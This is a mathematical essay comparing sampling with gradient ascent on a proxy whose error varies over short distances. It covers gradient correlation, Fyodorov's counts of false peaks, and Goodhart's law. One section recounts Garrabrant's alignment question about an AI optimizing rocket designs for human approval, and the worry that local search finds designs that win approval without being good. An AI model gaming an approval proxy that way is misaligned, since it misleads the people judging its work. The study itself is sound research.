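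Kleiber calculated the coherence between real forecasts of sea-level pressure around the equator and the later best estimates for the same days, using the first 90 days of 2014. In a fitted model, the correlation parameter was 0.73 for forecasts eight days ahead and 0.96 for forecasts one day ahead. But at the highest frequencies, the one-day forecasts were barely better than the long-range ones. Kleiber didn't compare pressure gradients, but doing so would give extra weight to those frequencies.

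### When gradients agree better than values

Dividing the formula for slopes by the formula for values gives a general condition for the effect to reverse. It depends on the average of ω² weighted by a field's power, which equals −K″(0)/K(0). Gradients agree less well than values if this average is larger for the error than for the target, and better if it is smaller. For squared exponentials the average is 1/ℓ², so the effect reverses when the error's correlation length is longer than the target's. In the example with two scales, the average is 1 for the target and about 1,100 for the error, even though the larger part of the error has the same correlation length as the target.

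Height maps can contain smoother errors. *Machine-learned global glacier ice volumes* uses a satellite height map whose absolute error is typically below 10 m. The relative error, which is the error in height differences between points, is typically under 2 m on gentle slopes and under 4 m on steeper ones. The absolute and relative figures are different kinds of statistic, but the size of the gap suggests that neighbouring points share much of their error. Using 10 m instead of 4 m in the slope calculation would have made the estimated slope error 2.5 times as large.

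Even a large error does little harm to the gradients if it varies slowly enough. But correlation can miss the harm done by a steady drift, because a drift adds a constant to the slope and correlation ignores constants. Suppose the target is V(x) = sin x and the error is W(x) = 2x. The slope of U = V + W is cos x + 2, which has a correlation of exactly 1 with the target's slope, cos x. But it is positive everywhere, so an optimizer that climbs U moves to the right forever and passes over every peak of V. A drift is harmless only if its slope is small compared with the target's. In the random-field model this problem doesn't arise over a large region, since a stationary field has an average slope of zero. In a region much smaller than the error's correlation length, however, the error's slope is nearly constant, so one should check the cosine between the gradients as well as their correlation.

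### Errors that depend on the target

If V and W are not independent, the formulas need one more ingredient, the cross-covariance

K_VW(h) = Cov(V(x), W(x + h)).

The covariance between the slopes of V and W at the same point is −K_VW″(0), by the same calculation as for a single field. Write a = −K_V″(0), b = −K_W″(0) and c = −K_VW″(0). Then

ρ₁ = (a + c)/√(a(a + b + 2c)).

Replacing a, b and c with K_V(0), K_W(0) and K_VW(0) gives ρ₀. With c = 0, the formula reduces to the one for independent errors.

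When the error is much smaller than the target, dependence between them can hardly change ρ₀, but it can change ρ₁ greatly if the error is steeper than the target. In the running example, W is ten times as steep as V, so the formula alone would allow any value of ρ₁ from −1 to 1.

Two fields can be correlated only to the extent that they have power at the same frequencies, because coherence cannot exceed 1. This gives a tighter limit. For two squared-exponential fields on a line, the largest possible correlation between their slopes is (2s/(1 + s²))^(3/2), where s is the ratio of their correlation lengths. At s = 100 this is 0.0028, and ρ₁ must lie between 0.097 and 0.102. An error that varies over much shorter distances than a smooth target therefore behaves almost as if it were independent of the target, whatever produced it.

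The error's dependence on the target matters more if the target has fine detail. Let V = A + B, where A has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation length of 1, and B is independent of A with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation length of 0.01. The table compares three proxies that treat the detail B differently. The last column gives the gradient correlation for an error that has the same kernel as the actual error but is independent of V.

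| Proxy U | Error W | ρ₀ | ρ₁ | ρ₁ with an independent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + 1.5B (exaggerates the detail) | 0.5B | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.895 |
| A (leaves the detail out) | −B | 0.995 | 0.0995 | 0.709 |
| A − B (inverts the detail) | −2B | 0.980 | −0.980 | 0.449 |

Dependence between the error and the target improves the gradient of a proxy that exaggerates the target's fine detail, because the error slopes the same way as that detail. But if the proxy inverts the detail, the dependence makes its gradient worse. That gradient points almost directly away from the target's, even though the values have a correlation of 0.98.

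The proxy that leaves the detail out has the same two correlations as the running example, but here the proxy is smooth and the target is rough. An optimizer that climbs A reaches the top of a broad hill, where V is also high, give or take about 0.1, whereas in the running example an optimizer that follows the exact gradient soon stops on a small bump in the error. A low gradient correlation is therefore less worrying when the fine structure is in the target than when it is in the proxy.

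Real fields can share fine detail. Kleiber compared the heights at which the atmosphere reaches three different pressures, and found coherences that reached 0.54 to 0.70 at the highest frequencies. He suggests that this shared detail may come from how the weather model incorporates observations rather than from the atmosphere itself.

A misaligned map has an error that depends on the target in another way. Kleiber considers a field that is a shifted copy of another, U(x) = V(x − u). Each wave in one appears in the other at full strength, so their coherence has magnitude 1 at every frequency, but the waves are out of phase. For a squared-exponential target with correlation length ℓ, the value correlation is exp(−u²/2ℓ²) and the gradient correlation is (1 − u²/ℓ²)exp(−u²/2ℓ²). These are 0.88 and 0.66 for a shift of ℓ/2, and 0.61 and zero for a shift of ℓ. The gradients agree less well than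 the values even though the proxy and the target are equally smooth.

### Bounds without probability

Two classical inequalities limit the slope of an error without treating it as random. The first is the simplest case of the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality. Suppose that on the whole line the error never exceeds a in magnitude and its second derivative never exceeds M. Going a distance h to either side of x, the two values of W differ by at most 2a. They also differ by 2hW′(x), give or take at most Mh². Hence

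|W′(x)| ≤ a/h + Mh/2.

This holds for every h, and the right-hand side is smallest at h = √(2a/M), which gives

|W′(x)| ≤ √(2aM).

For the wave W(x) = 0.1 sin 100x, a is 0.1 and M is 1,000, so the bound on the slope is 14.1, while the true maximum is 10. Wherever the target is steeper than the bound, the proxy's slope must have the same sign as the target's. On a half-line the bound rises to 2√(aM), because points near the edge have neighbors for comparison on only one side.

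Without the bound M on the second derivative, a small error can have a large slope. For example, the error a sin(x/a²) never exceeds a, but its slope reaches 1/a, so making a smaller makes the error steeper. With M fixed, the bound on the slope is proportional to the square root of the bound on the error, so halving the slope bound requires an error bound four times smaller.

Bernstein's inequality replaces the limit on the second derivative with a limit on frequency. If W contains no angular frequencies above Ω and never exceeds a in magnitude, then

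|W′(x)| ≤ Ωa.

*Inequalities for Entire Functions of Exponential Type* (Frappier, 1984) states Bernstein's inequality for entire functions of exponential type, which include these band-limited errors. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Bernstein inequality* gives the version for finite sums of sines and cosines, where the r-th derivative is at most Ω^r a, and includes a single cosine as an example that reaches the bound. For 0.1 sin 100x, the inequality gives a maximum slope of exactly 10. The bound is proportional to a, so with a fixed frequency limit, halving the size of the error halves its maximum possible slope.

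An inequality due to Bohr and Favard gives a bound in the other direction, showing that an error made up only of short waves must be steep somewhere, however it arose. If an error contains no frequencies below Ω and reaches a magnitude of a, its slope must reach at least 2Ωa/π. For the same wave, this guarantees a slope of at least 6.4.

### Learning slopes from data

Many proxies are functions fitted to noisy measurements of the target. More data make both their values and their slopes more accurate, but the slopes improve more slowly. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, determined the best possible rates when one assumes only that the target has a certain number of derivatives. For a target with n coordinates and p derivatives, the typical error in an estimated derivative of order m shrinks with the number N of data points as

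N^(−(p − m)/(2p + n)).

Values correspond to m = 0 and slopes to m = 1. With p = 4 in one dimension, the exponents are 0.44 for values and 0.33 for slopes. Making the values ten times more accurate takes about 180 times as much data, and the same improvement in the slopes takes 1,000 times as much. In ten dimensions, the factors are about 32,000 for values and a million for slopes.

These rates also imply that the error's correlation length, its typical size divided by its typical slope, shrinks as N^(−1/(2p + n)). With p = 4 on a line, going from a thousand data points to a million makes the error 22 times smaller, but the error also varies over a distance 2.2 times shorter, so its slope falls only tenfold. As N grows, the amplitude ratio ε falls faster than the scale ratio s rises, so their product falls and the gradient correlation approaches 1, though more slowly than the value correlation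 does.

Estimating slopes at the best rate doesn't necessarily require a separate method. In *Naive Penalized Spline Estimators of Derivatives Achieve Optimal Rates of Convergence*, Antwi Boasiako and Staudenmayer (2022) studied penalized splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces and fitted with a penalty on roughness. They proved that simply differentiating a suitably fitted curve reaches Stone's rate, and that the required amount of smoothing shrinks with N in the same way for values and slopes. In their simulations with four derivatives, they measured exponents of 0.45 for values and 0.34 for slopes when they chose the smoothing by cross-validation, which tests the fit on held-out points. Another standard way of choosing the smoothing gave somewhat slower rates, especially for higher derivatives.

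Antwi Boasiako and Staudenmayer point out that an optimal rate doesn't guarantee good slopes from limited data. The result also depends on the fitting method. They cite 1990 work by Grace Wahba and Yonghua Wang on smoothing splines, a related method, where the best amount of smoothing does depend on the derivative one wants. A developer who tunes such a fit for accurate values may therefore get worse slopes than the data would allow.

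## Gradient ascent compared with picking the best of many samples

In the running example, the proxy's values have a correlation of 0.995 with the target's. Picking the best of 1,000 random points by proxy value gives an average target value of 3.23, compared with 3.24 when picking by the target itself. Starting from one random point on a line and following the same proxy's gradient up to a peak raises the target by only about 0.001 on average.

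### Selecting by value

When U and V are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the average target value among points with proxy value u is

E[V | U = u] = u Cov(U, V)/Var(U) = u/(1 + ε²) = ρ₀²u.

With ε = 0.1, the expected target value at proxy value u is 0.99u. A point with a proxy value of 3 has a target value of about 2.97, give or take 0.1, so 99 percent of its apparent advantage over an average point is real. Picking the best of more independent samples does not change that share, as the averages for different sample sizes show.

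| Number of samples | Proxy value of the winner | Target value of the winner | Target value when choosing by V itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.23 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.89 | 4.84 | 4.86 |

The error's correlation length does not matter here if the samples are far enough apart to be independent. It can matter in a dense search, because an interval ten units wide contains about three hills of V but hundreds of bumps of W, so someone who checks every point can pick the best bump on the best hill. The winning proxy value then overstates V by roughly 0.2, but the winner is still nearly as good as the best point available. If the error never exceeds a in magnitude, the value of V at the highest point of U is within 2a of V's maximum, because otherwise the best point of V would have a higher proxy value. This guarantee holds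 for any correlation length, but it requires searching the whole region.

The 99 percent figure depends on the Gaussian assumption. Suppose instead that the error is 10 at one point in 10,000 and zero everywhere else. Its variance is still 0.01 and ρ₀ is still 0.995. A sample of 100 points has a 1 percent chance of including a bad point, but a sample of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance, and a bad point in the sample is nearly always the one selected. If there is only one, its expected target value is zero, because the error is independent of the target. More generally, according to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, if the error has much heavier tails than the target, sufficiently strong selection on their sum yields large errors and no expected gain in the target.

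### One small step

The gradients of Gaussian fields are also Gaussian, so the same formula applies with slopes in place of values:

E[∇V | ∇U = g] = ρ₁²g = g/101.

A short step ηg along the proxy's gradient g raises the proxy by about η|g|² and the target by an expected 1/101 of that. About 1 percent of the apparent gain is therefore real, compared with 99 percent when picking the best of many samples. These shares are the squares of the correlations between proxy and target, which are 0.0995 for gradients and 0.995 for values.

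In an online discussion in 2019, John Maxwell pointed out that an independent error does not change the covariance between the gradients of the proxy and the target. As in the derivation of ρ₁, this covariance is Var(V′) along any coordinate. From a random starting point, the step η∇U therefore raises the target by ηE|∇V|² on average, to first order, however steep W is. The step η∇V, along the target's own gradient, would raise it by the same amount. On this view, the real share of the gain is 1 percent because the error makes the proxy rise 101 times as much as the target, not because it makes the target rise less.

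Maxwell's argument is correct, and it means that a steep independent error doesn't cancel the target's influence on the direction of the step. But it compares two steps with the same η, and the step along the proxy's gradient is about ten times as long. If the optimizer can move only a fixed distance, nearly all of its movement along the proxy's gradient is perpendicular to the target's gradient, and the target increases only about a tenth as much as it would along its own gradient.

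The argument also requires η to be very small, because a gradient describes the proxy only over distances well below the error's correlation length. Near a peak, gradient ascent becomes unstable once η exceeds 2/|U″|. The standard deviation of the second derivative is √3σ/ℓ², which is 1.7 for V and 1,732 for W, so η has to be about a thousand times smaller than it would for the target alone. This calculation doesn't describe an optimizer with longer steps, which can jump across some of the error's bumps.

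The average applies to a random starting point. After many small steps uphill, the optimizer is no longer at a random point of W, because it has moved towards one of the error's peaks, where the slope of W cancels the slope of V.

### Where the climb ends

Rice's formula, the general form of the earlier rule for counting zero crossings, also counts local maxima. At a local maximum the slope passes through zero from above, so one applies the rule to the slope, which has variance −K″(0), and to the second derivative, which has variance K⁽⁴⁾(0). For a Gaussian field the average number of maxima per unit length is therefore

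(1/2π) √(K⁽⁴⁾(0)/(−K″(0))).

*Expected Number and Height Distribution of Critical Points* (Cheng and Schwartzman, 2015) derives a formula for the expected number of maxima of an isotropic Gaussian field in any number of dimensions. On a line, with a squared-exponential kernel of length scale ℓ, it gives √3/(2πℓ) maxima per unit length. The target has 0.28 maxima per unit length, or one every 3.6 units, while the proxy has 27, or one every 0.036 units.

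The table keeps the error at a tenth of the target's size and varies only its correlation length.

| Scale ratio s | Real share of the gain from selection | Real share of the gain from a small step | Proxy maxima per unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 99% | 92% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 30 | 99% | 10% | 7.8 |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 27 |

At a scale ratio of s = 10, half of the proxy gain from each small step is also a gain in the target, but the proxy has seven times as many maxima as the target. False peaks become common once the error's second derivatives exceed the target's, which happens when εs² passes 1, at s of about 3. The gradient correlation doesn't fall substantially until s is about 10. Between these two ratios, the proxy's gradient usually points in a useful direction, but the climb often ends early at a false peak.

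For a Gaussian field on a line, the average height of the local maxima is √(π/2) × (−K″(0))/√K⁽⁴⁾(0), which is 0.72 for the target and 0.073 for the proxy. At the proxy's maxima, the target averages 0.0007, which is 1/101 of the proxy's average height there and about a thousandth of the target's average at its own maxima.

Gradient ascent reaches some maxima more often than others, because more starting points lead to wide peaks, so its average gain differs somewhat from these figures. For the two sine waves, with target V = sin x and error W = 0.1 sin 100x, we can calculate where every climb ends. On average, the target increases by 0.001 and the error by 0.1, whereas following the target's own gradient would increase the target by 1.

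The gain falls from a thousandfold to a negligible amount for two reasons. The climb covers about a hundredth of the distance that a climb on V would, and only about a tenth of that movement is in the right direction. In general, the gain is roughly 1/(εs²) of what V's own gradient would give when εs and s are both well above 1.

In one dimension, restarting gradient ascent recovers most of the lost target value. Climbing the proxy from each of 1,000 random starting points and keeping the peak with the highest proxy value again gives a target value of about 3.2. Almost all of the gain comes from selecting among the starting points.

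### Many dimensions

A random-field target in many dimensions has a huge number of peaks of its own, so the effect of the error is easier to see when the target is a single smooth hill. The physicist Yan Fyodorov solved this case in 2004 in *Complexity of Random Energy Landscapes*, which adds a random Gaussian field to a parabolic bowl as a simple model of how glasses get stuck in disordered arrangements. Turning the bowl upside down gives the target V(x) = −(μ/2)|x|², where μ is the curvature of the hill, and the random field is the error W.

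Without the error there is one stationary point, the summit. With it, the average number of stationary points is

E|det(μI − H)|/μⁿ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of W, and I is the identity matrix. The formula compares the curvature of the bumpy hill with that of the smooth one. On a line it is just the average of |μ − W″|/μ. For μ = 1 and the error from the running example, that gives about 1,380 stationary points, half of them maxima, on a hill that had only one.

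With n coordinates, the determinant is a product of n factors, so the number can grow exponentially with n. Averaging the absolute value of the determinant had been a serious technical obstacle. According to the review *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), Fyodorov was the first to turn the count for a class of Gaussian landscapes into a problem about random matrices, whose eigenvalue statistics mathematicians already knew. The answer has a sharp threshold. For a squared-exponential error it is

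μ_c = √n σ_W/ℓ_W².

If the hill's curvature μ is above μ_c, the average number of stationary points tends to one as n grows. If it is below, the number grows as exp(nΣ), with

Σ = ½(μ²/μ_c² − 1) − ln(μ/μ_c).

At half the critical curvature Σ is 0.32, so with 400 coordinates there are about e¹²⁷ stationary points to leading order.

Most of these stationary points are saddles, which gradient ascent can usually leave. The maxima matter more. Fyodorov and Nadal (2012), in *Critical Behaviour of the Number of Minima of a Random Landscape*, counted the corresponding minima of the bowl separately and found the same threshold. At half the critical curvature, the exponent for maxima is 0.07 per coordinate, compared with 0.32 for all stationary points, which still gives at least e²⁷ maxima with 400 coordinates. Just above the threshold, there is one maximum on average. The relative width of the transition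 in μ shrinks as n^(−1/3), so it is about 5 percent in 10,000 dimensions.

Because μ_c grows with √n, even a small, smooth error passes the threshold when n is large enough. For a hill with μ = 1 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation length of 1, the threshold is at n = 100. With 400 coordinates, the hill has half the critical curvature, so there are exponentially many false peaks.

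But the false peaks do little harm here because they lie close to the summit. In Fyodorov's calculation, each coordinate of a stationary point is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ_W/(ℓ_Wμ), the error's slope divided by the hill's curvature, which is 0.1 for this smooth error. The false peaks therefore have target values of about −2. A climber that starts with every coordinate at 1 or −1 has a target value of −200, so it makes up about 99 percent of the shortfall before it can get stuck on a false peak.

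The error in the running example has a standard deviation of 10, and the same climber starts in the middle of the false peaks. These peaks spread outwards until the hill becomes steeper than the error. The number of maxima is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless their locations are also known. Fyodorov (2013), in *High-Dimensional Random Fields and Random Matrix Theory*, shows that the count of stationary points extends simply to certain fields whose correlation length differs between coordinates, so the basic picture does not require isotropic error.

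In many dimensions, the best of many random samples can be far lower than a typical local maximum, which the running example on a line doesn't show. Cheng and Schwartzman give the distribution of a field's second derivatives at a point of known height. For a squared-exponential kernel in n dimensions, their result implies that typical local maxima are about 2√n standard deviations high, because at lower points the field still curves upwards in some direction. In 10,000 dimensions that is about 200 standard deviations, while the best of a million random points reaches only 4.9.

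A rough calculation in 10,000 dimensions, with ε = 0.1, shows that the better method depends on s. At s = 100 the climb covers a few hundredths of a unit at 84 degrees to the target's gradient and raises the target by a few tenths, so picking the best of 1,000 samples is about ten times better. At s = 10 the climb is ten times longer and its direction is much better. It raises the target by about 20, far more than picking the best of any feasible number of samples would, although half of the proxy's apparent gain is false. The proxy measures each sample's value accurately, but very few samples are good, so following a moderately misleading gradient can raise the target more than selection does.

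### How far the target can fall

So far the climber has mostly failed to improve the target. Whether it can also make the target much worse is a separate question. Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when people optimize for it, covers both outcomes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define it as optimizing a metric so far that further optimization is "ineffective or harmful". *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximizing the proxy raises the target less than maximizing the target would, is true almost by definition. The second, that strong optimization of the proxy eventually lowers the target, depends on the particular proxy and target.

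A simple inequality limits the fall. A climber that ends at least as high on U as it started satisfies

V(end) − V(start) ≥ −[W(end) − W(start)],

so the target can fall only by as much as the error rises. If the error always lies between −a and a, the target falls by at most 2a, however long the climb lasts and however steep the error is. On the hill map, with errors of about 1 m, the walker in fog may stop 100 m below the summit but will end at most a few metres lower than the starting point.

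For a Gaussian error, the limit is looser when the number of dimensions n is large, because the error has no fixed bound and its local maxima grow with √n. In 10,000 dimensions, the error in the running example can climb from about 0 to about 20, so the inequality alone would allow the target to fall by about 20. A climb from a random start doesn't produce such a fall, because the early steps almost always raise the target and the whole climb is too short for the target's gradient to change much.

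A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* made a similar point about its result for heavy-tailed errors, which the article calls catastrophic because selection does no better than choosing at random. The reader objected that this only returns things to the starting point, and that a catastrophe would leave them much worse than average. The same objection applies to calling the running example a disaster. Its optimizer wastes effort and reports progress that did not occur, which can be harmful in practice, but the target stays roughly where it was.

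The limit disappears if the error can grow without bound, as it often does away from the data a surrogate was fitted to. Suppose the target is V(x) = x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 1, and the data cover only 0 to 0.5. Over that range, the straight line U(x) = 0.75x + 0.016 fits V to within 0.016, and its slope always has the right sign. Following the line to x = 5 gives a proxy value of 3.8 and a target value of −7.5. The error rose by more than 11, so the target could fall a long way while the proxy rose.

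Gradient ascent failed here because it left the region containing the data, where the gradient was good. Short-range variation played no part. Picking the best of many samples between 0 and 0.5 would have given a target value close to 0.375, the highest available in that range. Maxwell's argument assumes errors of roughly constant size. He said this assumption was important because a machine-learning model's top-scoring points may lie far from its training data and owe their scores mainly to error.

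Sampling is safer in such cases because it never returns a point that the sampling distribution wouldn't produce, but this helps only if the proxy's worst errors lie outside that distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing a language model against a score: retraining it, choosing the best of several answers, and rewriting its prompt. A method can move far from the model's original behaviour in directions where the score is accurate, or move only slightly and settle on a nearby flaw. In a calculation over a small, fixed set of possible outputs, Wahi finds that moving the scoring flaw changes what each method favours. There is therefore no general ranking of the methods by how easily they exploit a proxy's errors.

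### Garrabrant's question and the simulation

Maxwell was replying to a question that Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, posted in 2019. Garrabrant often thought of optimization as sampling points until one had a high proxy value, and he wanted to know how badly this misrepresents gradient descent and other local searches. One practical concern was the use of human approval to judge an AI system's work. For example, a system could design rockets to written specifications while people look through the designs until they find one they approve, or it could use an accurate model of a human to optimize its designs for approval directly. Garrabrant suspected that approval would remain a good guide to quality under sampling, even with very many samples, but that local search would find designs that win approval without being good.

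Garrabrant proposed an experiment to compare the two methods:

1. Generate a target V and a proxy U, for instance by adding a random error or by training one neural network to imitate another.
2. Draw one set of points at random.
3. Draw a second set and improve each point by local search on U.
4. From both sets, keep only the points whose proxy values lie in the same narrow, high band.
5. Compare their average target values.

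Local search usually reaches higher proxy values than sampling, so comparing their final results would mix this advantage with any difference in how much of the gain is real. Comparing them at the same proxy value separates the two effects.

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran a version of the experiment. Their target was a neural network with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden layers of ten neurons. They first trained it on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could learn them too easily. The proxy was a second network of the same design, trained on the target's values at only 50 random points. They then drew a million random points and made a second set by improving each one with 50 gradient steps on the proxy. They sorted both sets into narrow bands of proxy value and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

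At equal proxy values, points from local search fairly consistently had lower target values than points from random sampling. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then trained the proxy to match the target's gradients at the sampled points instead of its values. With this proxy, local search gave higher target values than random sampling at the same proxy value. They also checked the method for two possible faults. The bands introduced a bias of at most 0.01, which they considered negligible. When they replaced gradient steps with picking the best of 100 random points, the difference from plain sampling disappeared, as expected, because that procedure uses only the proxy value.

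The reversal is good evidence that the accuracy of the proxy's gradients matters for local search separately from the accuracy of its values, but it is weaker evidence about correlation length. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen didn't report how far the error's values stay similar or how well the two gradients agreed. With only 50 points in a ten-dimensional cube, which has 1,024 corners, the proxy's error was probably substantial almost everywhere. The error also came from fitting the target, so it may not have been independent of it. Some of the second proxy's advantage may come from extra data, since it learned from 500 numbers (ten gradient components per point) and the first learned from 50 (one value per point).

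Comparing points at equal proxy values also hides the main drawback of gradient ascent in the running example. Most climbers stop after gaining about 0.1 and never reach a proxy value of 2, so the comparison leaves them out. On a line, among points with a proxy value of 2, random points have an average target value of 1.98 and local maxima of the proxy average 1.91. The difference has the same sign as in the simulation but is only 0.07. Maxwell suggested comparing the best few results from each method instead, and expected local search to do better on that measure. In the running example on a line, the two methods would be practically equal, at about 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

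Several other replies to Garrabrant argued that the answer depends on the shapes of the functions. One compared local search to water flowing downhill in the United States. Water that starts at a random place is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because far more land drains into the river. Similarly, working rockets may be surrounded by many near-working designs, while a design that merely manipulates its human judge may be fragile and isolated. If so, local search would find good rockets more often than its critics expect. The same reasoning supports Maxwell's warning about the opposite case, where the error has sharp peaks with broad bases and gradient ascent will find peaks that random sampling almost never hits.

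Vanessa Kosoy discussed a case where local search on a proxy works well in practice. The proxy is a neural network's average error on its training data, and the target is its average error on new data. The point x is the list of the network's parameters, and the difference between proxy and target comes from the choice of training examples. The bounds that classical learning theory gives on this difference are too weak to explain why training by gradient descent succeeds. Kosoy pointed to results suggesting that it succeeds for functions that are smooth in a suitable sense.

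### Proxies that leave out a trade-off

One respondent rejected random functions as a model of how proxies fail. If the error is independent of the target and one knows nothing else about it, the expected target value is highest where the proxy is highest, so there is no reason to stop optimizing. The respondent argued that real failures come from the causal structure behind the target. Many factors affect an outcome through a network of causes and effects. People notice that some factor in the middle predicts good outcomes, and they optimize it. This works if every path from their actions to the outcome passes through that factor. Otherwise, they may sacrifice other factors that matter. In the standard story, managers judged Soviet nail factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

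The reply added that such trade-offs appear only after the easy improvements have been made. A wasteful factory can make both more and better nails. Once it uses all its steel and labour well, it can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker. A simulation that starts from random settings would therefore not show the effect.

Suppose a factory divides at most 1 unit of effort between quantity, q, and quality, r. The target is V = √q + √r and the proxy is U = √q, so the error is W = −√r. While some effort is unused, raising q raises both the proxy and the target. The target reaches its maximum of 1.41 at q = r = ½, where all the effort is in use. Moving all the effort to quantity then raises the proxy from 0.71 to 1 and lowers the target to 1.

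The error in this example has no fine structure, and gradient ascent and sampling fail in the same way. Along the line q + r = 1, both methods favour q = 1, because the proxy is highest there. Longer steps, smoothing or a more accurate count of the nails would not help.

Another participant, who had tried both kinds of simulation, agreed that random functions were a poor starting point but found random causal networks unsatisfactory too. People choose a measure by reasoning about causes, rather than by picking one at random from a network because it correlates well with their goal. They make mistakes or overlook ways others can exploit the measure.

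The causal objection limits what a theory of correlation length can explain, but the theory still applies to proxies fitted to data or calculated by approximation. Comparing proxy and target values would reveal the problem in the factory, because the proxy keeps rising along the line q + r = 1 after the target has begun to fall. The same comparison over a large region would not reveal the problem in the running example.

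## Longer steps and averaged gradients

The slope of the hill map at a single point has a correlation of only 0.20 with the real slope. The difference between the map's heights at two points has a correlation of 0.71 with the real difference when the points are 14 m apart, and 0.99 when they are 100 m apart. Over 100 m the hills typically rise or fall by 10 m, while the errors at the two ends together contribute about 1.4 m. With any proxy whose error varies over short distances, an optimizer can likewise compare values further apart, or it can average the gradient over a neighbourhood. Both methods need a distance that is long compared with the bumps of the error and short compared with the hills of the target.

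### Changes over a longer distance

The change in a field between two points a distance h apart has variance 2[K(0) − K(h)]. Changes in independent fields are independent, so the steps that gave ρ₀ and ρ₁ also give the correlation between the change in U and the change in V:

ρ(h) = 1/√(1 + [K_W(0) − K_W(h)]/[K_V(0) − K_V(h)]).

For very small h, each bracket is close to −½K″(0)h², so the h² cancels and ρ(h) approaches the gradient correlation ρ₁. When h is much longer than both correlation lengths, K(h) is nearly zero for both fields, so the ratio approaches ε² and ρ(h) approaches the value correlation ρ₀. The table gives values for intermediate h in the running example.

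| Distance h | Typical change in V | Typical change in W | Correlation ρ(h) | U and V change in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 54% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.995 | 97% |

Beyond about three of the error's correlation lengths, the typical change in the error stays at √2σ_W, while the change in the target keeps growing, roughly as hσ_V/ℓ_V. The two are equal at

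h ≈ √2 ε ℓ_V,

which is 0.14 in the running example and 14 m on the hill map.

The error's correlation length does not appear in this formula. If the error varied over a thousandth of a unit instead of a hundredth, the gradient correlation would fall from 0.10 to 0.01, but a comparison over 0.14 would be just as reliable. The comparison would also be just as reliable if the error were too rough to have slopes. The formula requires only that the error's values at the two ends be unrelated, which for squared-exponential kernels means εs of about 2 or more.

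When the error is smoother than the target, longer steps lower ρ(h). In the earlier example with ε = 1 and s = 0.1, ρ(h) is 0.995 for very short steps, 0.99 at one correlation length of the target, and 0.85 at ten. Someone who lengthens the steps without knowing whether the error is smoother than the target may therefore lose a good gradient.

A longer baseline also gives a better estimate of the target's slope at a point, up to a limit. The slope at x can be estimated by taking the difference between U(x + h/2) and U(x − h/2) and dividing it by h. In the running example, the correlation between this estimate and V′(x) rises from 0.71 at h = 0.14 to a maximum of 0.98 at h of about 1. Beyond that, the estimate gets worse because the target's slope changes too much between the two points.

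An evolutionary algorithm compares values, so it benefits directly from longer steps. From a random starting point on a line, its comparison is correct 95 percent of the time for a random change of length 1 and only 54 percent of the time for a change of length 0.01. Its comparisons become somewhat less accurate as it runs, because a point that has won several of them probably has a positive error, which a better point nearby has to overcome.

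Gradient ascent with a large step size η gains much less, because it takes its direction from the slope at one point. On a line with η = 0.01, a typical step is 0.1, or ten correlation lengths of the error, so the error's slope at each new point is nearly unrelated to the last. If we treat these slopes as independent, k steps move the optimizer by about 0.01k because of the target and 0.1√k because of the error. The two contributions become equal after 100 steps, but by then each has moved the optimizer one unit and the target's slope has changed. Averaging 100 slopes before taking a single step gives the same balance between target and error without moving the optimizer between slopes.

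### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Smoothing replaces U(x) by its average over random points around x. With Gaussian smoothing of width b,

U_b(x) = E[U(x + bz)],

where z is a list of n independent standard normal numbers. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradient, E[∇U(x + bz)], so an optimizer can follow U_b by averaging the gradients of U at nearby points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this identity requires the signs of the slopes. If one averages their absolute values, as some software does, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed function.

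The kernel of a smoothed field follows from the original kernel. The covariance between W_b(x) and W_b(x + h) is an average over two independent sets of random points, one around each location:

K_b(h) = E[K(h + b(z′ − z))].

Each component of z′ − z is normal with variance 2, so smoothing the field by b blurs its kernel with a Gaussian of variance 2b². A squared-exponential kernel already has the shape of a normal density with variance ℓ² along each coordinate. Blurring it adds the variances and lowers the peak:

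K_b(h) = σ² [ℓ²/(ℓ² + 2b²)]^(n/2) exp(−h²/(2(ℓ² + 2b²))).

The smoothed field is also a squared-exponential field, with squared correlation length ℓ² + 2b² and [ℓ²/(ℓ² + 2b²)]^(n/2) times the original variance. Its slope variance is its variance divided by its squared correlation length, so smoothing reduces slopes both by lowering the variance and by increasing the correlation length.

In the running example on a line, take b = 0.1. The squared length of the error grows from 0.0001 to 0.0201, and its standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.027. Its slope falls much further, from 10 to 0.19. The squared length of the target grows only from 1 to 1.02, and its slope falls from 1 to 0.985. The gradient correlation is now

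1/√(1 + 0.0351/0.9707) = 0.98,

compared with 0.10 before smoothing.

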